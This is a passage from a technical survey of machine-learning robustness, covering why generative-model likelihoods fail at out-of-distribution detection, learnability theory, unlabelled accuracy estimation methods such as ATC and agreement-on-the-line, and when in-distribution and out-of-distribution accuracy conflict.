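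He proposes a test for this mistake. When a class has leaked into the training data, it is almost perfectly separable with labels because the classifier has learned to recognise it, but detectors that don't use labels score below 0.65. In controlled trials, the test caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. It flagged only one of 24 standard benchmark pairings, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and he attributes that flag to the pair's intrinsic difficulty. This kind of leak therefore seems unlikely to explain most published failures. The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and the controlled trials used only two architectures and two small image datasets.

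### Why unfamiliar images can have high likelihood

Detectors that model the inputs themselves and flag those with a low probability density, instead of relying on a classifier, can fail completely. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, whose photographs show animals and vehicles. The model assigned a much higher density to SVHN's pictures of house numbers, which were unlike any it had seen, than to CIFAR-10 test images. House numbers averaged 2.39 bits per dimension and CIFAR-10 test images 3.46, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

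The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits (2.96 against 1.83), and with two other families of generative model. The whole distribution of likelihoods had shifted, so a few odd images were not responsible. But the effect ran in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood.

Glow converts an image *x* into a code *z* = *f*(*x*) through a series of reversible steps. Its log-likelihood has two parts,

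$$\log p(x)=\log p_z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|,$$

where the first is the density of the code and the second records how much *f* stretches or compresses space around *x*. The codes of house numbers had slightly lower densities than those of CIFAR-10 images, as one would hope, but the second term more than made up for it. That term was not the root cause, however. When the researchers built a version of Glow in which it was the same for every image, house numbers still had a higher likelihood.

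Their analysis of this simpler version attributes the difference to the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's density. In a toy case, each pixel of the training images follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the unfamiliar images are greyer, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The greyer pixels lie closer to 0, where a perfect model of the training data has its highest density. Their log-likelihood is therefore higher by an average of (1 − 0.25)/2 = 0.375 nats per pixel, or about 0.54 bits, which adds up over thousands of pixels. If the datasets swap roles, the more varied images lie far out in the tails of a narrow bell curve and have a very low likelihood, which reproduces the one-way effect.

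In high dimensions, the point of highest density can be highly unusual. Nearly all samples from a standard normal distribution in *d* dimensions lie about √*d* from the centre, where the density is highest. If images with 3,072 numbers followed this distribution, a uniform grey image at the centre would be unlike ordinary samples, which would lie about 55 away. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposed testing whether an input lies in the "typical set", where nearly all samples fall. The test helped in some cases, but its results on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models.

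*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) raises the possibility that the models' densities are wrong away from the training data. Some energy-based models give these outliers a lower likelihood, but the paper's experiments suggest that even their densities can be inaccurate there. A model can therefore rank two datasets in the desired order without learning the true density of either.

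### Why a perfect density would not be enough

Li and colleagues argue that even an accurate density is the wrong quantity. By Bayes' rule, how probable it is that *x* came from elsewhere depends on the ratio

$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x\mid\text{ID})},$$

and a generative model of the training data supplies only the denominator. In one of their examples, ID inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An accurate model of the ID inputs flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A wildly inaccurate model, centred far to the left, flags the largest values and gives 0.92. It performs better only because the OOD inputs happen to lie on the right. If they were centred on −2, its AUROC would be 0.08.

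The density also depends on the scale used to record the data. Suppose a measurement has a density of 0.1 at the value 1 and 0.005 at the value 100, so 100 looks more unusual. On a natural logarithmic scale, the densities become 0.1 and 0.5, so 1 looks more unusual. The ratio in the formula is the same on either scale, because changing the scale multiplies its numerator and denominator by the same factor.

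Irrelevant detail also misleads detectors. If a training set has equal numbers of dog and cat photographs but covers 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, a model that learns how common each breed is will give an average dog a hundredth of the likelihood of an average cat. These likelihoods are accurate but unhelpful for detecting other animals. Typicality has the same weakness, since it depends on which summary of the input one checks. The uniform grey image is atypical in its distance from the centre but typical in its average pixel value.

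The researchers saw similar conflicts in real models. As they deliberately made a density model of ImageNet features less accurate, by simplifying the covariance in Mahalanobis distance, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. A modern diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed badly on Textures. It could often reconstruct noisy pictures of textures accurately without having trained on them.

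Density and typicality are also single scores, so each misses some shifts. Jaziri and colleagues proved this by extending a 2021 result of Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath. The proof moves probability between inputs with equal scores. Suppose the training data form a round cloud centred on zero, and the score is the distance from the centre. If every new point falls in the right half of the cloud, at the usual distances, the left half is empty but the distribution of scores is unchanged. A detector can therefore work only for some set of shifts, and its designer chooses that set, knowingly or not.

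### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, worked out when a system trained only on ID data can learn to detect OOD inputs. Their classifier must label ID inputs correctly and give every OOD input an extra label. At test time, an unknown fraction α of the inputs is OOD. They call detection learnable if, as ID data accumulate, some training procedure approaches the lowest error that the available classifiers can achieve. The same procedure must do this for every combination of ID and OOD distributions under consideration.

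Their main necessary condition is

$$\inf_h\bigl[(1-\alpha)R_{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha R_{\text{out}}(h)\bigr]=(1-\alpha)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h),$$

where *R*_in(*h*) is the error of classifier *h* on ID inputs, *R*_out(*h*) is its error on OOD inputs, and "inf" means the lowest value that any available classifier can approach. The condition requires that being as good as possible on ID inputs does not conflict with being as good as possible on OOD inputs.

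Overlap between the distributions creates such a conflict. In the extreme case, where ID and OOD inputs look exactly alike, the best policy is to accept everything if α is below one half and flag everything if it is above. α can't be estimated from ID data, so no training procedure can reliably choose the right policy. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is therefore not learnable if every combination of distributions is possible, except for trivial sets of classifiers.

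Learning can fail even when ID and OOD inputs don't overlap. Suppose inputs are single numbers, and the detector must accept one interval and flag everything outside it. Half of the ID inputs lie between 0 and 1 and half between 2 and 3, while the OOD inputs lie between 1.2 and 1.8. The detector can avoid errors on ID inputs by accepting everything from 0 to 3, or avoid errors on OOD inputs by flagging everything, but no single interval does both. Allowing two intervals would solve this case, but the problem would return if the ID data formed three clumps with OOD inputs in both gaps.

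The paper's theorem about separated distributions covers such cases. It applies to sets of classifiers with limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension) in which at least one classifier flags any given input and there is no upper limit on how many inputs a classifier can accept. For fully connected networks, detection of separated distributions is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that requirement, but this helps little in practice because even a small colour photograph has 256^3072 possible versions.

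The positive results rely on additional assumptions. If the set of possible ID distributions is finite, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. Roughly, for each ID distribution, one classifier must be nearly optimal both on its ID inputs and on all the OOD distributions that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection can succeed when OOD images clearly differ from ID images in both content and style, and that developers should not expect one algorithm to work in every setting.

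*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) later extended the theory to the measures that researchers commonly use to evaluate detectors, and again found both impossibility theorems and conditions for success. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) showed that several negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, a weaker standard that lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. However, a developer who doesn't know which case applies may not know how much data is enough.

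### Detectors catch the shifts they were built for

According to the theory, detectors should work well on some shifts and poorly on others, and experiments show that they do. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark called BROAD, which covers five kinds of change from ImageNet: new classes, adversarial images, images made by generative models, corrupted images, and photographs that prominently show objects from two or more ImageNet classes. Most earlier research had concentrated on new classes. The table gives AUROC for a vision transformer.

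| Detector | New classes | Adversarial | Synthetic | Corrupted | Several classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Energy | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| Combined scores | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

All of these detectors detected new classes fairly well, but several were little better than chance on adversarial images. Averaging Mahalanobis distance over all layers helped with adversarial and corrupted images, whose changes may be more visible in early layers. But this averaging did much worse than chance on photographs with several classes, which it ranked as more familiar than ordinary ones.

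The last row is the researchers' own method, which models the joint distribution of several scores on ID data and flags unusual combinations. Its average over the five kinds of shift was 0.84, compared with 0.78 for the best single detector. With a convolutional network, its best version reached only 0.74, compared with 0.70 for the best single detector. Combining scores thus makes detection more even across kinds of shift, but it can only use information contained in at least one of the scores.

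Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, found an even sharper trade-off. They generated images that a person could reasonably label in two ways, such as a digit between a 3 and an 8, and included similar images in the training data, which made the ambiguous test images ID. They then compared 16 detectors on these images, on adversarial and corrupted ones, and on invalid inputs, such as pictures of clothing given to a digit classifier. The table gives AUROC for a digit classifier (MNIST) and then for a clothing classifier (Fashion-MNIST).

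| Detector | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.73 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.84 / 0.57 | not tested | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.88 / 0.70 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.49 |

Mahalanobis distance was good at everything except finding ambiguous images. MSP was excellent at that but mediocre at everything else. Missing ambiguous images is not really a mistake, since they came from the training distribution, but it would be a serious weakness in a system that relied on Mahalanobis distance to catch every doubtful case.

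The autoencoder's results on invalid inputs resemble the likelihood failure. It reconstructed clothing badly when trained on digits, and detected it almost perfectly. But an autoencoder trained on clothing could also reconstruct the simpler shapes of digits, and its AUROC fell to 0.49. Both datasets consist of small greyscale images, so the sizes of these differences may not carry over to harder tasks.

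### Can a detector catch errors instead?

One reply to Li and colleagues is that users often care less about where an input came from than about whether the prediction is right. In BROAD, for instance, the vision transformer was 85% accurate on clean images and still 77% accurate on one set of adversarial images designed to fool a different network. A detector that ignored most of those images would score badly at OOD detection but would let few additional errors through. Guérin and colleagues propose making error detection the goal, by judging monitors on the wrong predictions they discard.

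Simple confidence often works well for that purpose. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, tested how well several scores identified wrong predictions by systems that recognise actions from video and motion data. On the large Kinetics-600 dataset, MSP had an AUROC of 0.87 and energy 0.80. On the EPIC-Kitchens dataset, both scored about 0.77. The paper also cites evidence that outlier exposure, which helps with OOD detection, is ineffective for finding errors. Outlier exposure narrows the range of confidence on familiar inputs, which makes correct and incorrect predictions harder to separate.

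The choice of goal also changes what counts as a false alarm. Li and colleagues treat ImageNet photographs with several objects as ordinary inputs that a detector should accept, so high uncertainty on them counts as an error. Guille-Escuret and colleagues want a detector to flag such photographs, because a system that looks for dangerous objects might label a picture of a knife and a hat "hat".

Li and colleagues partly agree with this reply. They recommend that, where possible, models correctly handle blurred images or images from a new hospital's scanner instead of just flagging them. But the reply does not help with new classes, where every available label is wrong, so a missed OOD input is always a missed error. The network that confidently labelled dogs as trucks failed by both standards. Catching such errors requires information from outside the classifier's training data, such as examples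 or names of the things it is likely to encounter.

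## Can accuracy in a new domain be estimated without labels?

A hospital that plans to use a classifier may only need to know how many X-rays the classifier will get wrong, not which ones. Estimating the number is easier in one respect, because false alarms on some inputs can cancel out missed errors on others. The developer has labelled data from the original (source) domain and unlabelled inputs from the new (target) domain, and wants to estimate each candidate model's accuracy in the target domain. The best methods often give estimates within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. They tend to fail when models rely on spurious features, which is also when the choice of model matters most.

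### Average thresholded confidence

The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence, but networks are usually overconfident on unfamiliar data, so this estimate is too high. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses confidence only to sort cases into two groups. If *c*(*x*) is the model's confidence, *S* the source domain and *T* the target domain, ATC chooses a threshold *t* so that

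$$\Pr_{x\sim S}[c(x)<t]=\text{error on }S,$$

and then estimates the error on *T* as

$$\Pr_{x\sim T}[c(x)<t].$$

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 held-out source cases wrong, an error rate of 10%. The developer sets the threshold *t* just above the 100th-lowest confidence, so that 10% of these cases fall below it. If 500 of 2,000 unlabelled target cases fall below *t*, the estimated error rate is 25% and the estimated accuracy is 75%.

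The model can be right on some cases below the threshold and wrong on some above it. Of the 100 source cases below it, for example, 60 might be errors and 40 correct, with another 40 errors above it. ATC still gives the right total number of errors as long as the number of correct predictions below the threshold equals the number of errors above it. In a new domain, confident errors can make these two numbers unequal.

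Garg and colleagues proved that ATC can stay accurate under some changes in a spurious feature. In an invented example, a classifier adds two scores. The score for an animal's shape is spread evenly from 0 to 2 in favour of the right answer, and the score for the background is 1 for or against it. When the background is misleading, the total is wrong half the time and within 0.5 of zero half the time. When the background is helpful, the total is at least 1, so it is never wrong. With a threshold of 0.5, ATC estimates the error as the share of images whose total is within 0.5 of zero, which equals the true error however common misleading backgrounds become. If their share rises from 10% to 60%, the true error and the estimate both rise from 5% to 30%.

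ATC underestimates the error if the animals' shapes also become less distinctive. If the shape score runs only from 0 to 1.2, the classifier gets 83% of the images with misleading backgrounds wrong, but only 58% of them fall below the threshold. With misleading backgrounds in 60% of images, the true error is 50% and ATC estimates 35%. Garg and colleagues identified the same kind of failure in their model.

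The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy in their experiments. The method in the middle column estimates error from how often two separately trained networks disagree.

| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected images | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corrupted images | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
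| Satellite images (FMoW) | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Living-17, same subtypes of each class | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subtypes of each class | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC was the best of the three on every row, but its error nearly tripled on Living-17 when the images showed kinds of animal missing from the training data. This is extrapolation with the same class names, and a developer without labels would not know that the estimate had become so much worse.

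ATC also needs source data that the model has not trained on. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) argues that this assumption is increasingly hard to justify for large models trained on internet data. If leaked test cases make a source error of 10% look like 2%, ATC will set its threshold to match the incorrect 2% figure.

### Agreement-on-the-line

Another method uses the share of inputs to which two models give the same label, called their agreement, which can be measured without knowing the correct labels. Researchers had already found that when many models' accuracy in a new domain is plotted against their accuracy in the original one, the points often lie close to a straight line. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that the same is often true of agreement. When both linear relations were strong, the two lines had almost the same slope and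 intercept.

A developer can therefore find the line from agreement and use it to predict accuracy. The first step is to measure how often each pair of models agrees on source data and on target data. The developer then fits

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement on }T)=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement on }S)+b,$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, a rescaling that makes the points lie closer to a line. Putting a model's source accuracy in place of agreement on the right-hand side gives an estimate of its target accuracy.

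For ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set for ImageNet, the agreement line had *a* = 0.972 and *b* = −0.274. A model with 80% source accuracy has Φ⁻¹(0.80) = 0.842, so the line gives 0.972 × 0.842 − 0.274 = 0.544, which corresponds to an accuracy of 70.7%. The line through the models' true accuracies gives 68.7%, two points lower.

Baek and colleagues call this method ALine-S. A refined version, ALine-D, also uses each model's agreement with the others on the target data. Its average error was at most about 2 points on most shifts where the lines fitted well. The lines fitted poorly on two datasets, Camelyon17 (the tissue images from several hospitals) and iWildCam (wildlife photographs from automatic cameras). ALine-D's average error on these was about 5 points, compared with 12 for ATC.

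A poor fit of the agreement line is a useful warning because a developer can check it without labels. In Camelyon17, the agreement line explained only 23% of the variation, and the accuracy line only 26%. But this check assumes that agreement and accuracy will keep behaving alike, which a developer cannot confirm with unlabelled data. The two lines also seem to match only for neural networks. They did not match for random forests and several other kinds of model.

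### An upper limit on the error

A developer deciding whether a model is safe to use may care more about not overestimating its accuracy than about having estimates that are close on average. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023), ATC overestimated accuracy in 70% of the main comparisons, by an average of 8.4 points when it did. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore looked for an upper limit on the model's error instead of a best guess.

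Their method resembles Detectron, which trains a second model to contradict the first on new inputs. The disagreement discrepancy between a model *h* and a second classifier *h′*, called the critic, is

$$\Delta(h,h')=\epsilon_T(h,h')-\epsilon_S(h,h'),$$

where ε_T(*h*, *h′*) and ε_S(*h*, *h′*) are the shares of target and source inputs on which the two disagree. If the critic were the true labelling rule, the discrepancy would be exactly the amount by which the model's error rises in the new domain. Nobody knows the true rule there, so the method trains a critic to make the discrepancy as large as possible. It then assumes that the true rule's discrepancy is no larger, so that

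$$\epsilon_T(h)\le \epsilon_S(h)+\Delta(h,h').$$

For example, suppose the model's source error is 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 4% of source inputs and 29% of target inputs. The discrepancy is 25 points, so the upper limit on the target error is 35%. A further term for chance variation in the samples adds 3.4 points with 10,000 examples from each domain and 99% confidence, but it would add about 19 with only 68 target examples.

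The assumption is plausible only if the critic is flexible enough. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics that take either the network's internal features or its logits as input. They argue that if every simple rule that fits the source data implies a low target error, it is more likely that the error is low than that the true rule is very complicated. This is the unanimity idea again, with a preference for simple rules instead of a complete list. The table gives results for models that were not trained to make the two domains look alike.

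| Estimate | Average gap from true error (points) | Cases where the true error was within the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% |
| Limit, critic uses all features | 28.1 | 100% |
| Limit, critic uses logits | 15.0 | 99% |
| Same, without the sampling term | 8.3 | 76% |

The safest limit was so loose that it would often rule out a good model. Using logits cut the average gap almost in half, and the limit still held in nearly every case. But it held in only 75% of cases for models trained to make source and target features hard to tell apart. A critic that agrees with the model in one domain and disagrees in the other has to tell the domains apart, so this training makes the critics the method needs harder to find.

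Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, also found that with more than two classes, the loss that trains the critic can miss the largest discrepancy even with unlimited data, which makes the limit too low. The loss compares the critic's logit for the model's chosen class with the average of its other logits, but the critic disagrees with the model whenever any one of those is higher. A replacement loss without this flaw gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 comparisons. At very high confidence levels, however, the limits from both losses failed more often than the confidence level allows. Rosenfeld and Garg had not reported these excess failures, perhaps because they left out the models with deliberately similar features, which Marchant and colleagues included in their replication.

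### Why every method needs an assumption

Two labelling rules can match all the source labels and still differ on unfamiliar target inputs. Suppose one rule agrees with the model on every target input and the other disagrees on every one. The model's target accuracy is then 100% under the first rule and 0% under the second, but the source data and unlabelled target inputs are the same in both cases. Any method that estimates accuracy from these data must return the same estimate in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least 50 percentage points in one of them.

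The problem can remain even when the target inputs look entirely familiar. Consider a scan that comes back positive for 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy ones, and a model that calls every positive scan "ill". In the source clinic, 20% of people are ill, so 26% of scans are positive and the model's error is 10%. In a new clinic, half the scans are positive. There are at least two possible explanations:

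- The disease is more common there, but it affects scans in the same way. Half the patients are then ill, and the error is still 10%.
- Doctors refer more people whose scans are positive, but a positive scan means the same as before. About 31% of positive scans then belong to healthy people, and the error is 17%.

The first change is a label shift, in which the classes become more or less common but each class looks the same. The second is a covariate shift. Garg and colleagues use a similar pair to show that a method that estimates accuracy correctly for one shift must be wrong for the other. They also prove that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined only if the data and assumptions determine how target inputs relate to labels. Estimating accuracy for any possible classifier is therefore as hard as finding the best one.

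Information from outside the source data can help to choose between such explanations. A second model can supply it, but only where it has learned something the first has not. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the model's predictions with those of CLIP, which was trained on a much broader range of images, and measures how closely the original model matches the combination. This reduced the average error only slightly, from 6.72 points for the best earlier method in the comparison to 6.53. With a different outside model, the error was 7.32, higher than the earlier method's.

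Other recent methods refine how to convert a model's confidence into an accuracy estimate. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) adjusts confidence separately for each class, because one overall correction can work badly when some classes are rare. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains a separate evaluator that is meant to give both a single figure for accuracy and a range. Neither change removes the ambiguity in the clinic example.

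### Which shifts can the methods handle?

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on 29 target datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it measured the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies. This correlation is 1 if the method ranks the models perfectly, 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the true one, and −1 if its ranking is exactly reversed. Many earlier papers reported correlations above 0.95, but they compared only models with the same architecture. *ODP-Bench* ranks models with different architectures together, which is harder and closer to the choice developers face.

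The four best methods overall were ATC, the agreement method, COTT and neighbourhood invariance. COTT compares the model's predictions on target data with the labels in source data, and neighbourhood invariance checks whether predictions stay the same when inputs change slightly. The agreement method had a correlation above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, ATC on 19, and COTT on 18. The results depended heavily on the kind of shift.

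| Target data | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Neighbourhood invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| New backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | −0.51 |
| Waterbirds | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 | −0.19 |
| CelebA | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0.03 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | −0.79 |

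In the last three datasets, the target data contain only the subgroup that models usually find hardest. In CelebA, for example, most blond people in the training data are women, and the target images show blond men. Models learn to associate blond hair with women and confidently label these men "not blond", the kind of error that upsets ATC's balance. Some of the subgroups are small (CelebA's has 180 images), so the exact correlations are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain values as low as −0.83.

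Yu and colleagues tested whether the methods fail on any narrow subgroup or mainly where there is a strong spurious correlation. They used PACS, which contains images of seven kinds of object in four styles, such as photographs and sketches. Within each category there was no strong spurious correlation, and five of the methods had average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. The same five averaged 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.28 on CelebA and −0.50 on CheXpert. This supports their view that spurious correlations are a main cause of the failures, but PACS differs from the other datasets in many ways. A more decisive test would vary the strength of a spurious correlation within one dataset.

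### Picking a model by its estimated accuracy

Ranking candidate models by estimated accuracy works well for corrupted images or newly collected photographs of familiar things, but it is much riskier when the models may rely on different features.

The skin-lesion classifier that uses surgical ink has a true error of 30% in a clinic where no lesion has ink on it, but most of its predictions there may still be confident. If only 4% of the new cases fall below its confidence threshold, ATC estimates its error at 4%. The classifier that ignores ink has a true error of 11%, but if 12% of cases fall below its threshold, ATC estimates its error at 12%. A developer who trusted these estimates would choose the ink classifier, with a regret of 19 points.

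ALine-S can never favour a more robust model over the most predictive one, because it applies the same rising line to every model's source accuracy and so always ranks the models in order of source accuracy. It can still estimate how far accuracy is likely to fall. ALine-D can favour a more robust model because it also uses each model's agreement with the others on the target data. On Camelyon17, however, the ranking from agreement in ODP-Bench was closer to reversed than to correct. The agreement line fitted poorly there, which would have been a reason not to use it.

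Choosing the model with the lowest upper limit on its error is more cautious, but it can also fail. If the ink classifier's features still describe the lesion itself, a critic may find a rule that agrees with the classifier on the archive but labels many unmarked lesions as cancer. The limit would then rise, giving the developer a warning. The critic cannot find this rule if the network has discarded that information, and the limit may then be far too low.

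Even a few labels from the new domain can replace these methods' assumptions with a direct estimate of accuracy. If a specialist labels 100 randomly chosen images from the clinic and a model gets 80 right, its estimated accuracy is 80%, with a standard error of 4 points, whatever caused the shift. That is precise enough to distinguish the two skin-lesion classifiers, whose true accuracies are 70% and 89%.

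## When is the most predictive model not the most robust one?

The two skin-lesion classifiers, one of which uses surgical ink, were an invented example. On many real benchmarks, the models that do best on familiar data also do best on unfamiliar data, so there is no need to choose between the most predictive model and the most robust one. Some researchers have concluded that spurious features rarely do much harm in practice, while others argue that the usual tests can't detect it.

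### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, documented the pattern with more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. For each pair of data sources, they trained many models on the first, measured every model's accuracy on both, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. The points lay close to a line once both axes used the probit scale, Φ⁻¹, which agreement-on-the-line also uses:

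$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f))\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f))+b.$$

Here *f* is any of the models, and *a* and *b* are the same for all of them. The probit scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts almost three times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%.

The fit was often close. R² was 0.996 for ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. On wildlife photographs from new cameras, it was 0.881 for pretrained models but only 0.536 for models trained from scratch. In experiments on CIFAR-10, training for longer, using more data or changing model size moved models along the line. Earlier theory had not predicted this regularity. It only limits how far ID and OOD accuracy can differ, and within that limit a model with higher ID accuracy than another could still have lower OOD accuracy.

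If all the candidates lie exactly on a rising line for every distribution in the stated set 𝒬, the model with the lowest ID error also has the lowest error on each of them, so the most predictive model is also the most robust. Miller and colleagues concluded that improving ID performance reliably improves OOD performance, although they left open whether it is the best way to do so. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had already found that, across seven datasets, carefully tuned ERM matched methods designed for new domains. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) predicts a similar pattern in language models, so it removes the effect of in-domain performance before testing whether success on one OOD dataset goes with success on another.

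Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. On Camelyon17, the tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% ID accuracy had anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation. CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise also broke the pattern. Such scatter makes ID accuracy a poor guide to robustness, but the two conflict only when models with higher ID accuracy tend to have lower accuracy on the shifted data.

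### Falling lines on real data

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such lines by comparing more varied models. They started from ten networks that others had trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds. For each network, they retrained only the last layer, using ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data (epochs), which gave 1,000 models trained by ERM.

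They then repeated the retraining with a method that produces 24 different last layers at once. It adds to the usual classification loss a penalty

$$\lambda\sum_{x}\sum_{i<j}\nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h),$$

where *h* is the frozen network's features for a training image *x*, and ∇g_i(h) is how strongly the largest logit of the *i*-th layer responds to each feature. The penalty is high when two layers respond to the same features in the same way, so training pushes them to use different ones.

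In nearly all of the ten groups, more epochs of ordinary retraining raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. The pattern was much clearer among the more varied models, where OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy, peaked and then fell, so the best model for the new hospital was not the best one on familiar data.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such patterns by comparing too narrow a range of models. When they plotted only the ERM models trained for ten epochs, with all ten groups together, the plot showed a vertical band of models with similar ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy instead of falling lines. Selecting only the models with the highest ID accuracy will produce such a band whatever the full relation looks like. They cite one benchmark whose creators reported no correlation after tuning every model to 98–99% ID accuracy.

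Falling patterns also appeared on four of five other datasets, this time without the diversity penalty. One was Waterbirds, whose creators deliberately paired most training birds with a matching background but did not keep this pairing in the test data. The shift was more natural in another dataset, where a language model sorted research abstracts into 172 subjects and the test abstracts came from a different period than the training abstracts.

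Teney and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common the conflict is. The best published methods for Camelyon17 exceed both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in the paper's experiments, so the conflict is not a fixed limit on what any model can achieve. Those methods add knowledge about the task that ordinary training lacks. More data of the same kind probably wouldn't help, as with the cows on grass.

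*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can also be enough to make ID and OOD accuracy negatively correlated. A model presumably has to use irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels, and those features may behave differently in OOD data.

### Benchmarks that leave the spurious feature useful

A rising line may also reflect the choice of test data. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many benchmarks for robustness to spurious features never make those features harmful. A benchmark is "misspecified" if its shift cannot reveal that a model relies on these features. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen), states that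 for a shift to reveal this reliance, the relation between the spurious feature and the label must reverse in the OOD data or become sufficiently weak compared with the noise.

A simple calculation shows what "sufficiently" means. Let the label *y* be 1 or −1. A reliable feature equals *y* plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a spurious feature equals *sy* plus separate noise of the same size. In training, *s* = 1, so the two features are equally informative. A model adds the reliable feature to *w* times the spurious one and predicts the sign of the total. Its accuracy is

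$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+ws}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}\right).$$

| Weight on spurious feature | ID (*s* = 1) | Half strength (*s* = 0.5) | No relation (*s* = 0) | Reversed (*s* = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| *w* = 0.5 | 91% | 87% | 81% | 67% |
| *w* = 1 | 92% | 86% | 76% | 50% |

The model that relies most on the spurious feature still beats the one that ignores it when the feature keeps half its training strength. Ignoring the feature becomes better only when its strength falls below about 41% of the training level. On a benchmark with a milder shift, the model that uses the feature fully would therefore score higher, even though relying on that feature could be disastrous elsewhere. The values in the half-strength column also rise and then fall slightly as ID accuracy increases, much like the pattern on Camelyon17.

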